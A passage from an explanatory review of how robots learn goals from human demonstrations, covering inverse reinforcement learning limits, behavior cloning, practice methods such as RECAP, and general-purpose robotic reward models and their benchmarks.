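Choosing the simplest account doesn't reliably rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any planner and reward that fit the behavior can generate the policy with one more short instruction, "run the planner on the reward", so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The first three absurd accounts are almost as simple as that limit allows, because a few lines of code can build each one from the policy. The fourth reverses the signs of both the planner and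 the reward in the sensible account, which adds hardly any code.

The last step of the argument is weaker because Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible account has to specify the strength of each bias in each situation, and that people's judgments of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. The sign-reversal result doesn't depend on this conjecture. Both results assume a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the sensible account has the shortest program. Counting computing time as well as program length doesn't rule out the absurd accounts.

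The theorem applies to a learner whose only assumption about people is that simpler explanations of their behavior are more likely, and every practical method assumes more than that. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. They infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, but designers could build some of them into a learner.

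Several researchers have tried adding assumptions about particular biases. According to Hong and colleagues, Reddy and colleagues inferred rewards more accurately by also learning a person's mistaken beliefs about how a system moves. Shah and colleagues tried to learn general biases from similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating a short-sighted person as noisily rational led to very poor inferences. Assuming the right type of bias often gave much better inferences, even when the assumed strength was wrong.

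Other kinds of evidence can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who might want to win money or to flatter her opponent by losing. Her decision to call a bet fits either goal, but how she reached it could reveal which one she had. For the cup, an engineer could ask the operators why they went left, or move the camera to the other side. If the camera had no effect, the split should stay at 60% left and 38% right. If the effect was 0.26 and reverses with the camera, the split should become about 48% and 50%. The engineer would first have to suspect the camera, and would then need a few hundred recordings with the camera on each side to detect that change reliably.

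### How accurate does the human model have to be?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates. If the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies exactly when the demonstrator's most likely actions are the optimal ones. For the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about β. A model that instead assumes the demonstrator behaves perfectly tolerates no errors.

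The camera effect passes the first test on the original table because the left route is both the most popular and the best. If the camera had favored the right route, so that 60 operators went right and 38 went left, the learner would have inferred that people prefer longer trips. Passing the test also guarantees nothing once the dynamics change, for example when someone adds a rim around the table.

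A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measured the error in the inferred reward as a distance from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies alike. For the Boltzmann and maximum entropy models, an arbitrarily small change in behavior can produce a very large error. A slightly wrong discount factor or model of the dynamics can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 from the true reward, a distance at which the two are nearly unrelated.

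These results may be less serious in practice than they seem. When a person barely cares about something, their choices about it are almost random, so a tiny change in behavior can reverse the inferred preference. If the operators had split 50 to 48 in favor of left, two of them switching to right would have reversed the sign of the length weight. But the weight's size would have been only about 0.2 per meter either way, and the laptop penalty would still have dominated the robot's choices. The distance measure ignores the overall scale of a reward, so it can count a reversal of very weak preferences as a complete failure. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that other measures, or a restricted set of possible rewards, might allow weaker guarantees.

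Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They also prove that a tiny error in the human model can ruin the inference when actions are continuous, but their proof changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under two further assumptions, they show that

average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

The error in the human model is the average divergence between the person's true action probabilities and those the model assumes. The first assumption is that a single reward fits the data best. The second, *strong log-concavity*, requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards by at least c as the reward weights vary. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla.

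They tested the relationship in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from the player's behavior. The ten players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made the assumed model more like a clone of these players, the error in the inferred position fell steadily. This result is encouraging, but a robot engineer would seldom have such a clone for people whose goals are already known.

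Skalse and Abate object that real data rarely identify a single best reward, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues deliberately set the first problem aside, and they give a simple navigation example in which log-concavity fails.

Even when both assumptions hold, c can be so small that the bound guarantees little. With a length weight of 1 and no camera effect, the cup model would predict 54% left, 44% right and 2% straight. The real shares differ from these by only six percentage points, but that difference more than doubles the estimated length weight. The two detours differ in length by 0.2 m, so a small change in the split implies a large change in the weight. If they differed by 2 m, the same camera effect would shift the estimate by only 0.13. Engineers can therefore make reward inference less sensitive to habits by recording choices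 between clearly different options.

### How much do poor demonstrations hurt a clone?

Cloning needs no model of the demonstrator, but its results depend on the demonstrator's skill. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations per task in simulation from each of six operators: two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. The resulting benchmark, robomimic, is still in use, for example in *RoMAN-Flow* (2026). The table gives success rates for policies with direct access to object positions. "Memory" means the network could also use earlier observations.

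| Demonstrations | Can | Can, memory | Square | Square, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 inexperienced | 57% | 92% | 22% | 39% |
| 100 adequate | 72% | 95% | 27% | 45% |
| 100 experienced | 83% | 99% | 59% | 66% |
| 100 experienced + 100 inexperienced | 76% | 100% | 47% | 73% |

Operator skill mattered more on Square, where the robot fits a nut over a peg, which takes more precision than moving a can. Adding the inexperienced operators' recordings hurt the plain clone but helped the one with memory, so a demonstration's value depends on the model being trained as well as the operator. Even the clone with memory did worse on Square when trained on the mixed set than when trained on 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator, which gave 84% success.

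### Selecting demonstrations by their effect

Engineers can discard demonstrations that look unusual, slow or inconsistent. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) lists similarity, compatibility, uncertainty and information gain among the measures in use. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that such rules can do worse than choosing demonstrations at random. They instead estimate how each demonstration affects the trained policy's success.

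They first train a clone, run it several times and label each trial +1 for success or −1 for failure. An *influence function* then estimates how giving a demonstration slightly more weight in training would change the log-probability of each action in those trials. The demonstration's score is

average over trials of (outcome / H) × (sum of its influences on the trial's actions)

where H is the number of steps. A demonstration scores well if it makes the actions in successful trials more likely and those in failed trials less likely. Engineers can remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations, or use the scores to choose which new recordings to add. On robomimic, Agia and colleagues matched the best diffusion policies with less than a third of the data in some cases. All the demonstrations in their setting had succeeded at the task, so some successful demonstrations evidently made the clone worse.

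*Quality over Quantity* (2026) also uses influence functions but needs no trials. It scores training data by how much the data reduce prediction error on a small set of demonstrations that represent the desired behavior.

Both methods depend on someone's judgment about the goal. *CUPID* requires someone to decide what counts as success, and *Quality over Quantity* requires someone to choose the reference demonstrations. If evaluators count every cup that reaches the far side as a success, their labels give *CUPID* no basis for removing the two trips over the laptop. If they count coffee on the keyboard as a failure, *CUPID* may remove them, although a clone that goes straight over the laptop 2% of the time would give evaluators only about one such trip to judge in 50 trials.

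These judgments are a form of outside information that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs. They are much easier to supply than a full account of human bias, because an evaluator can recognize a spill without knowing why it happened. But the trained policy keeps only the effects of the selection and can't apply the evaluator's standard to a new scene. Habits that don't affect success also survive. If left-hand and right-hand trips with the cup always succeeded, they would score equally on average, so the clone would keep favoring the left because of a camera the robot may no longer use.

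## Can a robot do better than its demonstrators without knowing their goal?

Behavior cloning has no built-in way to correct demonstrators' habits, such as favoring the left because of a camera, or to pick out a better method that only a few of them use. If 5 of 100 operators use a faster grip, a perfect clone uses it 5% of the time.

Recordings alone can't guarantee that a robot will do better than its demonstrators without some assumption about what people want. A policy that beats the demonstrators under some reward R does worse than they do under −R, and Armstrong and Mindermann's sign-reversal argument shows that behavior alone can't rule out either reward. Assuming that people usually choose well would rule out −R, but reward inference starts from that same assumption.

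Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, restate a related limit on how closely a clone can match its demonstrators. With T demonstrations of a task that has H steps and S possible states, the clone's expected reward falls short of theirs by at most a constant times

H²S log T / T

Without information about the reward, no other method can guarantee a much smaller shortfall from the demonstrators' performance than behavior cloning does. More demonstrations shrink this shortfall towards zero, but they don't guarantee that the robot will do better than its demonstrators.

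### When a copy beats the original

A clone can still outperform the people it copies if their errors are independent. Suppose 100 operators try to put the cup down on the same spot, and each misses by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 cm. A regression policy learns the average position, which is typically within about 0.2 cm of the spot. But a diffusion policy that matches the operators' distribution also reproduces their 2 cm scatter.

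Taking the most common action has a similar effect. If operators get each of ten steps right 90% of the time, only 35% of their attempts contain no mistake, while a policy that always takes the most common action could get every step right. Neither method removes an error that most operators share, such as the one caused by the camera.

A clone can also combine the strengths of different people. Suppose one operator grips the cup properly 90% of the time but carries it without spilling only 50% of the time, and another does the reverse. Each succeeds in 45% of attempts. A clone that copies each operator half the time at both stages succeeds in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Copying the better operator at each stage would give 81%, but the cloning loss doesn't indicate which operator is better.

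### How π*0.6 learns from its own attempts

The exceptions above show that imitation can sometimes beat its demonstrations, so Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) slightly overstate the limit when they claim in *π*0.6* that it can at best match them. But getting from 49% to 81% takes information about which attempts went well. Physical Intelligence's RECAP method adds that information. It trains a VLA on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections by people who take over when the robot goes wrong.

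Training starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, followed by fine-tuning on the target task. The robot then attempts the task repeatedly, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. RECAP turns these labels into rewards:

- 0 at the end of a successful attempt
- a large penalty at the end of a failed attempt
- −1 at every other step

In a successful attempt, the total reward still to come is therefore minus the number of steps left.

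A *value function*, a separate network similar to the policy but smaller, learns to predict that total from the camera images and the instruction. RECAP scales the totals for each task to lie between −1 and 0 and divides that range into 201 bins. The network learns to give a high probability to the bin containing the actual total, and its estimate, V, is the average of the bins weighted by their probabilities. In one recording, V dropped when the robot's arm swung up and crumpled a shirt it had folded.

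RECAP uses these estimates to calculate each action's *advantage*, which shows whether the robot is progressing faster or slower than expected:

A = (reward over the next N steps) + V(N steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the value function predicts 400 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. Before scaling, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the later prediction were 380, the advantage would be −30.

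The method then reduces the advantage to a binary label. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold for the task get the text "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive. The policy learns to imitate all the actions, with the label as an extra input that is sometimes left out during training. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the positive label.

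As with π0.7's quality labels, Bayes' rule implies that asking for a positive action changes each action's probability in proportion to its chance of having a positive label. Suppose that the robot picks up part of an espresso machine by the rim 80% of the time and by the handle 20% of the time. If 25% of the rim grips and 75% of the handle grips have a positive label, asking for a positive action raises the share of handle grips from 20% to 43%. Amin and colleagues can also strengthen the effect by dividing the policy with the label by the policy without it and raising that ratio to a power β:

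improved π(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) × [π(a | o, positive) / π(a | o)]^β

With β = 2, the handle's share becomes 69%, so the better grip overtakes the more common one. Most of the tests used β = 1. If the advantages are accurate, the new policy should do at least as well as the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. The robot can then collect new attempts and repeat the process.

### What practice achieved

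Amin and colleagues compared the final policy with several others, including one with the same pretraining that was fine-tuned only on demonstrations of the task. The table shows the final policy's gains over that one. *Throughput* is the number of successful completions per hour.

| Task | Time limit | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | Throughput up 50%; success was already high |
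| Fold button-up shirts | 500 s | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Assemble, label and stack boxes | 600 s | Throughput doubled after two rounds, following an initial drop |

Success exceeded 90% on every task except the button-up shirts. The robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These long runs are good evidence of endurance, although we can't tell from the 13-hour figure alone how many drinks failed.

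The T-shirt policy improved after two rounds of 300 attempts, without any human corrections. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often made the earlier policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. In a test added to a later version of the paper, Amin and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations and corrections but not on the robot's own attempts. This policy did worse at folding T-shirts and shorts than the one trained on all three.

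All the baselines are policies, so these results show that practice improved on cloning, but not that the robot outperformed its operators. The researchers also tested the robot in the same setting where it had practiced, so the results don't show whether that practice would still help if somebody moved the espresso machine.

### Who decided what counted as better?

People specified RECAP's goal, so it didn't have to infer from the demonstrations that collars should face up. Annotators judged each attempt against criteria for the task, such as the quality of the fold or whether any coffee had spilled, and the researchers combined these judgments into the success label. They also penalized every extra step, which made speed part of the goal whether or not the demonstrators cared about it.

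This choice could make a robot worse by its operators' standards. Suppose the robot receives 50 commands a second and can carry the cup along the left-hand route in 400 steps or straight over the laptop in 300. If annotators only check that the cup arrives, the straight route always scores higher. If they count a spill as a failure, with a penalty worth 2,000 steps, the straight route still scores higher as long as fewer than 5% of trips end in a spill. The size of the penalty sets that 5% threshold, and nobody asked the operators whether they would accept that risk to save two seconds.

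Labeling also takes human effort, which some projects try to avoid by using pretrained evaluators. π0.7 learned partly from recordings of the RECAP policies, so it benefited indirectly from the same human labels.

### Practicing on an inferred reward

A robot can also practice using a reward inferred from the demonstrations. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) did this with π0.5 in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*. They used the log-probability reward from coherent soft imitation learning, which scores an action by how likely a policy trained to copy the demonstrators is to take it.

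Their method addresses a common problem in fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning often uses a *critic*, a network that estimates the future reward after each action. If a good clone starts practicing with an untrained critic, the critic's errors push it away from what it has learned, and it may spend much of its practice recovering. Watson and colleagues noted that a changing reward estimate can have the same effect.

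Scherer and colleagues therefore make the policy, reward and critic consistent before practice starts. They fine-tune π0.5 on the demonstrations and freeze it, then train a much smaller policy to imitate the same data. They use this small policy's log-probabilities to define a fixed reward under which it is already optimal. They then train the critic on the demonstrations with this reward, so that its first estimates support the small policy's behavior. During practice, only the small policy and the critic change, and the robot executes the average of the small policy's action and π0.5's.

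They tested the method on six simulated tasks, with 200 demonstrations for each and up to 500,000 steps of practice. The rival methods used a *sparse reward*, which was −1 at every step until the policy completed the task. The table gives *regret*, a measure of how much success a policy missed over the whole practice period. It ranges from 0 for a policy that always succeeds to 5 for one that never does.

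| Task | π0.5 without practice | π0.5 with ten times the demonstrations | Inferred reward | ResFit (sparse reward) | Similar learner, sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | not tested | 0.29 | 0.64 | 1.79 |
| Coffee | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 3.12 |
| Mug Cleanup | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1.06 | 0.73 | 4.12 |
| Threading | 4.30 | 4.90 | 1.04 | 4.90 | 4.83 |
| Nut Assembly | 3.90 | 2.30 | 3.60 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
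| Hammer Cleanup | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3.54 |

The last column is the most informative comparison because that learner started from the same kind of cloned policy and used the same data. It differed only in its reward and in how strongly training kept it close to the cloned policy. The inferred reward led to far better results on every task except Nut Assembly, where the gap was smaller. ResFit, the strongest competing method, did slightly better on Coffee and Mug Cleanup. The largest gain was on Threading, a precise insertion task, where success rose from 14% to 92%.

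Scherer and colleagues claim an improvement on all six tasks in their abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their wording in the full paper, "maintains or improves", better describes the small change on Nut Assembly.

They also had a real arm push a cube along a track with a rounded tool that the cube easily slid off. After about 28 minutes of practice, the robot succeeded almost every time. A copy of π0.5 trained on the same amount of extra demonstration data succeeded about half the time. The experiment covered a single task, with 25 test attempts at each stage.

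The inferred reward improves on π0.5 mainly by drawing the robot back whenever it drifts from what the demonstrators did. Scherer and colleagues acknowledge that it also reinforces the demonstrators' bad habits, such as hesitation. In the cup example, practice on this reward would make the robot less likely to repeat the two crossings over the laptop, but it would also strengthen the preference for the left that came from the camera. This reward is highest for the most common action, whereas RECAP can favor an uncommon one because people judged the results.

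Even this method gets some information about its goal from outside the demonstrations. In simulation, a success signal from the environment ended each attempt. When every step has a negative reward, as in the earlier version of the method, ending sooner is better, so the signal provides some of the information that RECAP gets from its annotators.

### Can practice find an action the clone never takes?

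Reweighting actions by their results can't make a robot take an action whose probability is zero. A clone can easily miss an action that its demonstrators would sometimes take. Only 2% of the cup operators go straight over the laptop, so a set of 20 recordings has a 67% chance of containing no straight trip. A clone that exactly matches those recordings will never go straight. If somebody moves the laptop to the left, the straight route becomes the best one, but the robot can't discover this by practicing with the clone's actions.

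Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that even the best possible imitator can lack the actions it needs to match its demonstrator, however long it practices. In the cases they construct, the chance of this is at least 50% when the clone is trained on too few demonstrations. Practice also takes longer when the clone still takes an action but does so less often than the demonstrator. If it takes the action a tenth as often, it needs about ten times as many attempts to try it.

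*Posterior behavioral cloning* keeps such actions available by allowing for uncertainty about the demonstrator. In the simplest version, every way of choosing among the actions is equally plausible before the robot sees any data. An action that appears n times in T recordings of a state, where A actions are possible, then has a probability of

(n + 1) / (T + A)

With three routes and 20 recordings, the unseen straight route gets a probability of 1/23, or about 4%. With 2,000 recordings and still no straight trips, it would get 0.05%. The policy therefore departs from the demonstrators' actions most often where it has the fewest recordings.

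Extra variety could make the robot perform worse before it starts practicing, but Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that their version performs about as well as an ordinary clone at that stage. They adapted the method to diffusion policies and report that it makes reinforcement learning more efficient in simulation and on real robots. The method needs no reward during cloning, but someone has to supply one for the practice that follows.

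Practice can also make a robot's attempts less varied. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) found that a VLA's attempts became more alike during reinforcement learning, while its success leveled off too early. Training on only the 512 most varied of every 1,024 attempts worked about as well as training on all of them. The researchers then grouped the demonstrations by style and had the policy practice each style. Average success on LIBERO reached 98.2%, compared with 96.8% for the same training without styles.

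On four real tasks, π0.5 succeeded 65% to 75% of the time before practice and 90% to 95% afterwards, with 20 or 40 practice attempts per task and some human corrections. The method with styles beat a similar one without them by an average of 6.25 percentage points, or about one more success in the 20 attempts used to test each task. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that after 70 attempts, an observed success rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate from 80.5% to 95.9%. The gain from practice is therefore much better established than the gain from styles.

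### Simulation, real practice or more demonstrations?

Roboticists disagree about how to build on today's behavior-cloned robots. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to develop as language models did, which first learned by imitation and are now trained mostly by reinforcement learning. His main argument is that a model that only observes can develop causal confusion, like the cloned car that waits for its dashboard light before braking. Practice exposes such errors because the model learns from the results of its own actions.

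Vedder also thinks it is unworkable for people to correct a robot on every new task until it is reliable. He is highly confident that the answer is to copy real scenes into a conventional simulator, let the robot practice there, and then return it to the real world. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) similarly argues that physical testing is slow and failures are costly, while one real task can become many simulated versions. World Labs has a commercial interest in this view because it has just acquired a robot-simulation company.

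Simulation has worked well for walking. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes how the company Figure trained a humanoid to walk in a simulator and transferred the result to a real robot without changes. But he says this approach works less well for many other tasks. A simulator has to reproduce whatever matters to the task, which for laundry includes how cloth folds and slips. According to NVIDIA, rebuilding a single scene realistically can take more than an hour.

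According to argmin's *Reticulating Splines*, nobody knows how accurate a simulator has to be, and in one driving study a crude model did as well as a detailed one. Variety may matter more than accuracy. When Chen and colleagues gave π0.5 extra practice in a simulator, it improved on the tasks it practiced but hardly at all when objects swapped places.

Practicing in the real world avoids the simulator's errors and exposes the robot to the mistakes it makes at work. It can also be fairly quick. At 200 seconds each, 300 attempts at folding a T-shirt take at most 17 hours of robot time, or about four hours on each of four robots. But people still had to label the attempts, reset the scene and sometimes intervene, and Amin and colleagues used an average of about 200 GPU-hours to retrain the policy in each round.

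If robots were already doing useful work, they could collect this experience as they went. But robots have to be useful before anyone will deploy them, and making them useful takes a lot of data. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem" in Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*.

That is one argument for collecting more demonstrations first. Understanding AI reports that the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks has only 3,500 hours, a tiny amount compared with the text available to language models. Collection is also becoming cheaper. It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* credits portable recording equipment with advancing the field by letting researchers gather data outside the laboratory. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from a 2026 robotics conference, says that the Chinese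 company Maniformer has collected over a million hours since February and pays people about $12 per usable hour to do housework with its grippers. At that rate, a million hours would cost about $12 million.

Scherer and colleagues found some support for both practice and demonstrations. On Nut Assembly, a long task that π0.5 usually failed, ten times as many demonstrations raised success from 22% to 54%, while practice helped little. On Threading, the extra demonstrations didn't help, but practice solved most of the problem. A robot may need enough demonstrations to succeed occasionally before practice can make it reliable.

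Simulation and real practice both need a way to measure success. A simulator can automatically check whether a cup has reached the far side of the table, and can easily do so millions of times, but somebody still has to write that check.

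## Do general-purpose reward models recover the goal?

A *robotic reward model* is a trained evaluator that scores a robot's behavior, usually from video, against a description of the task. The same model might score towel folding, drawer opening and cup delivery, which could spare engineers from writing a new check for every task.

IRL looks for a reward that explains what demonstrators did. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that reward models instead score how far a task has advanced. For a new task, a person states the goal in words, such as "the cup is on the far side of the table", and the model determines what that looks like from a particular camera.

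Stating the goal removes much of the ambiguity in IRL, but only for the part of the goal that is stated. In the cup example, the instruction is just to get the cup to the other side. A model that scores routes by the literal instruction gives all three the highest score, including the one over the laptop.

### Five kinds of score

Reward models measure different things. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and sorts them by what their output measures.

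| Kind | Question | Methods | Possible output for the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | 12 | "Not done" |
| Progress | How far along is it? | 29 | 60% |
| Comparison | Which attempt, state or action is better? | 23 | The second attempt |
| Value | How much time or reward remains? | 26 | Six seconds to go |
| Hybrid | Several of these at once | 24 | 60%, and not done |

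Estimates of progress and predictions of success can differ after a setback. If a robot delivers the cup and then knocks it over, its progress should fall sharply, but a value model that predicts eventual success may still give a high score if the robot usually recovers. RECAP's value function, which predicts the steps remaining until success, is a value model of this kind.

### RoboReward: making failures out of successes

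A reward model trained only on successes learns little about when to give a low score, and most robot datasets contain few failures. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) addressed this by pairing successful videos with new instructions. They took up to 1,200 demonstrations from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment and gave each one the top score of 5, then used language models to write other instructions for the same video. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot earns partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" and the minimum score of 1 for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos short to create unfinished attempts, and added real successes and failures from RoboArena that people had scored.

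This produced 45,072 training examples, which they used to fine-tune two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, to predict the score from 1 to 5. They measured the mean absolute error,

average of |predicted score − correct score|

on 2,831 test examples whose labels people had checked. The comparison covered 22 models, some of which appear here.

| Model | Error, all tests | Error, RoboArena only |
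|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| RoboReward 4B, trained without the constructed failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on the constructed failures greatly reduced the 4B model's overall error but barely changed its error on RoboArena, where the failures are natural. The failures in most of the other test videos came from the same relabeling and cutting, so the overall error may have fallen partly because the model had trained on failures made the same way.

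The scores were still good enough to train a robot. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a diffusion policy on two tasks, with 20 test attempts for each result. When RoboReward 8B scored the training attempts, success rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. The final rates were 75% and 90% with human scoring, and 10% and 45% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Neither task setting was in RoboReward's training data, so some of what it had learned about success carried over to new scenes.

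### Robometer: comparing attempts

It is hard to say whether a failed attempt was 30% or 50% complete, but easy to say that it was worse than a success. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, built a reward model around this difference. Their dataset has more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people, and includes many failures that have no progress score. The training loss has three parts:

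L = L_progress + L_preference + L_success

The progress target for frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames is t/T. The success part trains the model to recognize the final frame. The preference part is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the better of two videos. Some pairs show a success and a failure at the same task. Others show two different tasks with the instruction for only one of them, or a normal clip and a copy with part of the action played backwards.

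To see what each part contributed, the researchers trained partial versions and tested them on 976 recordings that they had made for the purpose. *Value-order correlation* (VOC) measures how closely a score rises with time in successful videos. *Kendall's τ* measures how well final scores rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

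| Training | VOC | Kendall's τ | Average gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.31 means about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. VOC hardly changed, so a test based on VOC alone would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

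In a test on a real robot arm, Robometer's scores raised the success rate of Physical Intelligence's π0 from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes of practice. The smaller RoboReward model raised it to 55%. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues report that RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

### TOPReward: the probability of one word

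General-purpose vision-language models may already contain much of what a reward model needs. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that open models estimate progress poorly because they are bad at writing numbers, even when they can interpret the video. Their method therefore avoids asking for a number. The prompt contains the video so far and a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, then asks whether the statement is true. The score is

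r_t = log p("True" | video up to time t, instruction)

Qwen3-VL 8B distinguishes correct instructions from incorrect ones well without robot-specific training. Successful videos averaged a log-probability of −1.68 (about 19%) with the correct instruction and −5.04 (about 0.6%) with instructions from other tasks. However, these probabilities are not the actual chance of success, since even successful attempts typically get only 19%.

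The scores can also improve cloning. Chen, Harrison and colleagues gave more weight to demonstration steps where the score rose. Across six tasks on a small robot arm, with partial credit for completed subtasks, the total rose from 28.7 to 40.7 out of 60. Each task had only ten attempts, but performance improved on all six.

Published comparisons of TOPReward and Robometer disagree about which is better. Chen, Harrison and colleagues report a VOC of 0.94 for TOPReward and 0.86 for Robometer, while Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues report 0.40 and 0.94. The teams used different videos, but the setup may matter too, since Chen, Harrison and colleagues found that wrapping the prompt in a chat format can substantially reduce TOPReward's performance. Each team also had more reason to tune its own method than its rival's.

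### Progress or elapsed time?

The progress target t/T is the fraction of the recording that has passed. In a smooth, successful demonstration, progress and elapsed time rise together, so a network can fit these labels either by recognizing how far the task has advanced or by estimating how long the robot has been working.

Suppose every demonstration with the cup takes ten seconds, and a robot gets stuck after four. Its progress stays at about 40%, but a score based only on elapsed time reaches 80% four seconds later. As with the laptop that never moved, more demonstrations of the same kind would not distinguish progress from elapsed time.

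VOC can't detect the problem because any score that rises with elapsed time gets a high VOC. In the survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues, a dummy model that ignored the video and reported the elapsed time got a perfect VOC of 1.000, higher than every real evaluator.

Designers have tried several ways to break the link. Robometer's training includes partly reversed clips, in which the target score falls. GVL shuffles the frames before a vision-language model scores them. But Wang, Niu and colleagues warn that reversed video can be physically implausible. When a robot drops a cup, the cup falls and may roll away, which looks nothing like a reversed video of the robot picking it up.

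### A test on real failures

Liang, Lin and colleagues built the RRM-Bench-1K benchmark to separate progress from the cues that usually accompany it. It has 1,117 videos of policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot. Annotators marked when the robot achieved or lost each part of the task, and whether each camera showed enough to judge it. The researchers tested 27 evaluators, including specialized reward models and recent general-purpose models.

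Four groups of videos, called contrast suites, cover cases where a plausible-looking attempt may deserve no credit. The table gives one example from each suite, with scores from nine evaluators.

| Suite | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot makes a watering motion but doesn't water the plant | Six of nine kept or raised their scores |
| Broken constraint | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Only one ended near zero |
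| Lost achievement | The robot shelves books, then knocks the shelf off the table | Five fell nearly to zero, and two ended higher than before |
| Hidden view | The wrist camera doesn't show the robot putting a bottle opener in a drawer | Most scored this success far lower than from the front camera |

The best evaluators were good at ranking finished attempts. In 28 tasks with attempts of varying quality, the attempt that GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest was the most complete one 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Across all attempts, every one of the 10% that Robometer scored highest was a full success, whereas random selection would have given 47%. These models could already help engineers choose training data.

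The models differed much more in how often they credited failures. The researchers counted a failure as wrongly credited if it scored at least as high as the median full success at the same task. Of 34 failures involving motion without effect or a broken constraint, Flora-Rewarder, a specialized model, wrongly credited 3%, GPT-6.1 Sol 6% and Robometer 9%. TOPReward wrongly credited 56%, but that figure is probably unfair to the method, because the survey used a version that rescales each video's scores so that the highest becomes 1. A failed attempt whose probability of "True" rises from 0.1% to 1% then ends with the same score as a success that reaches 90%. Chen, Harrison and colleagues use this rescaling only to follow progress within one video.

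Scores during an attempt were less reliable than final scores. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best balance of missed setbacks (moments when progress fell) and false alarms, but it detected only 24% of setbacks when it scored whole videos. It detected 36% when it compared neighboring frames, but two-thirds of the setbacks it reported were false alarms. The labels make the task somewhat harder than necessary. About half of the labeled setbacks mark the end of a failed attempt that had received temporary credit under the labeling rules. If an evaluator never gave that credit, its score would not drop when the attempt failed, and the test would count this as a miss.

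The type of setback mattered a great deal:

- **Motion without effect.** When a robot completed an action that didn't advance the task, three of the best general-purpose models reported progress 9 to 10 percentage points more often than when nothing relevant happened.
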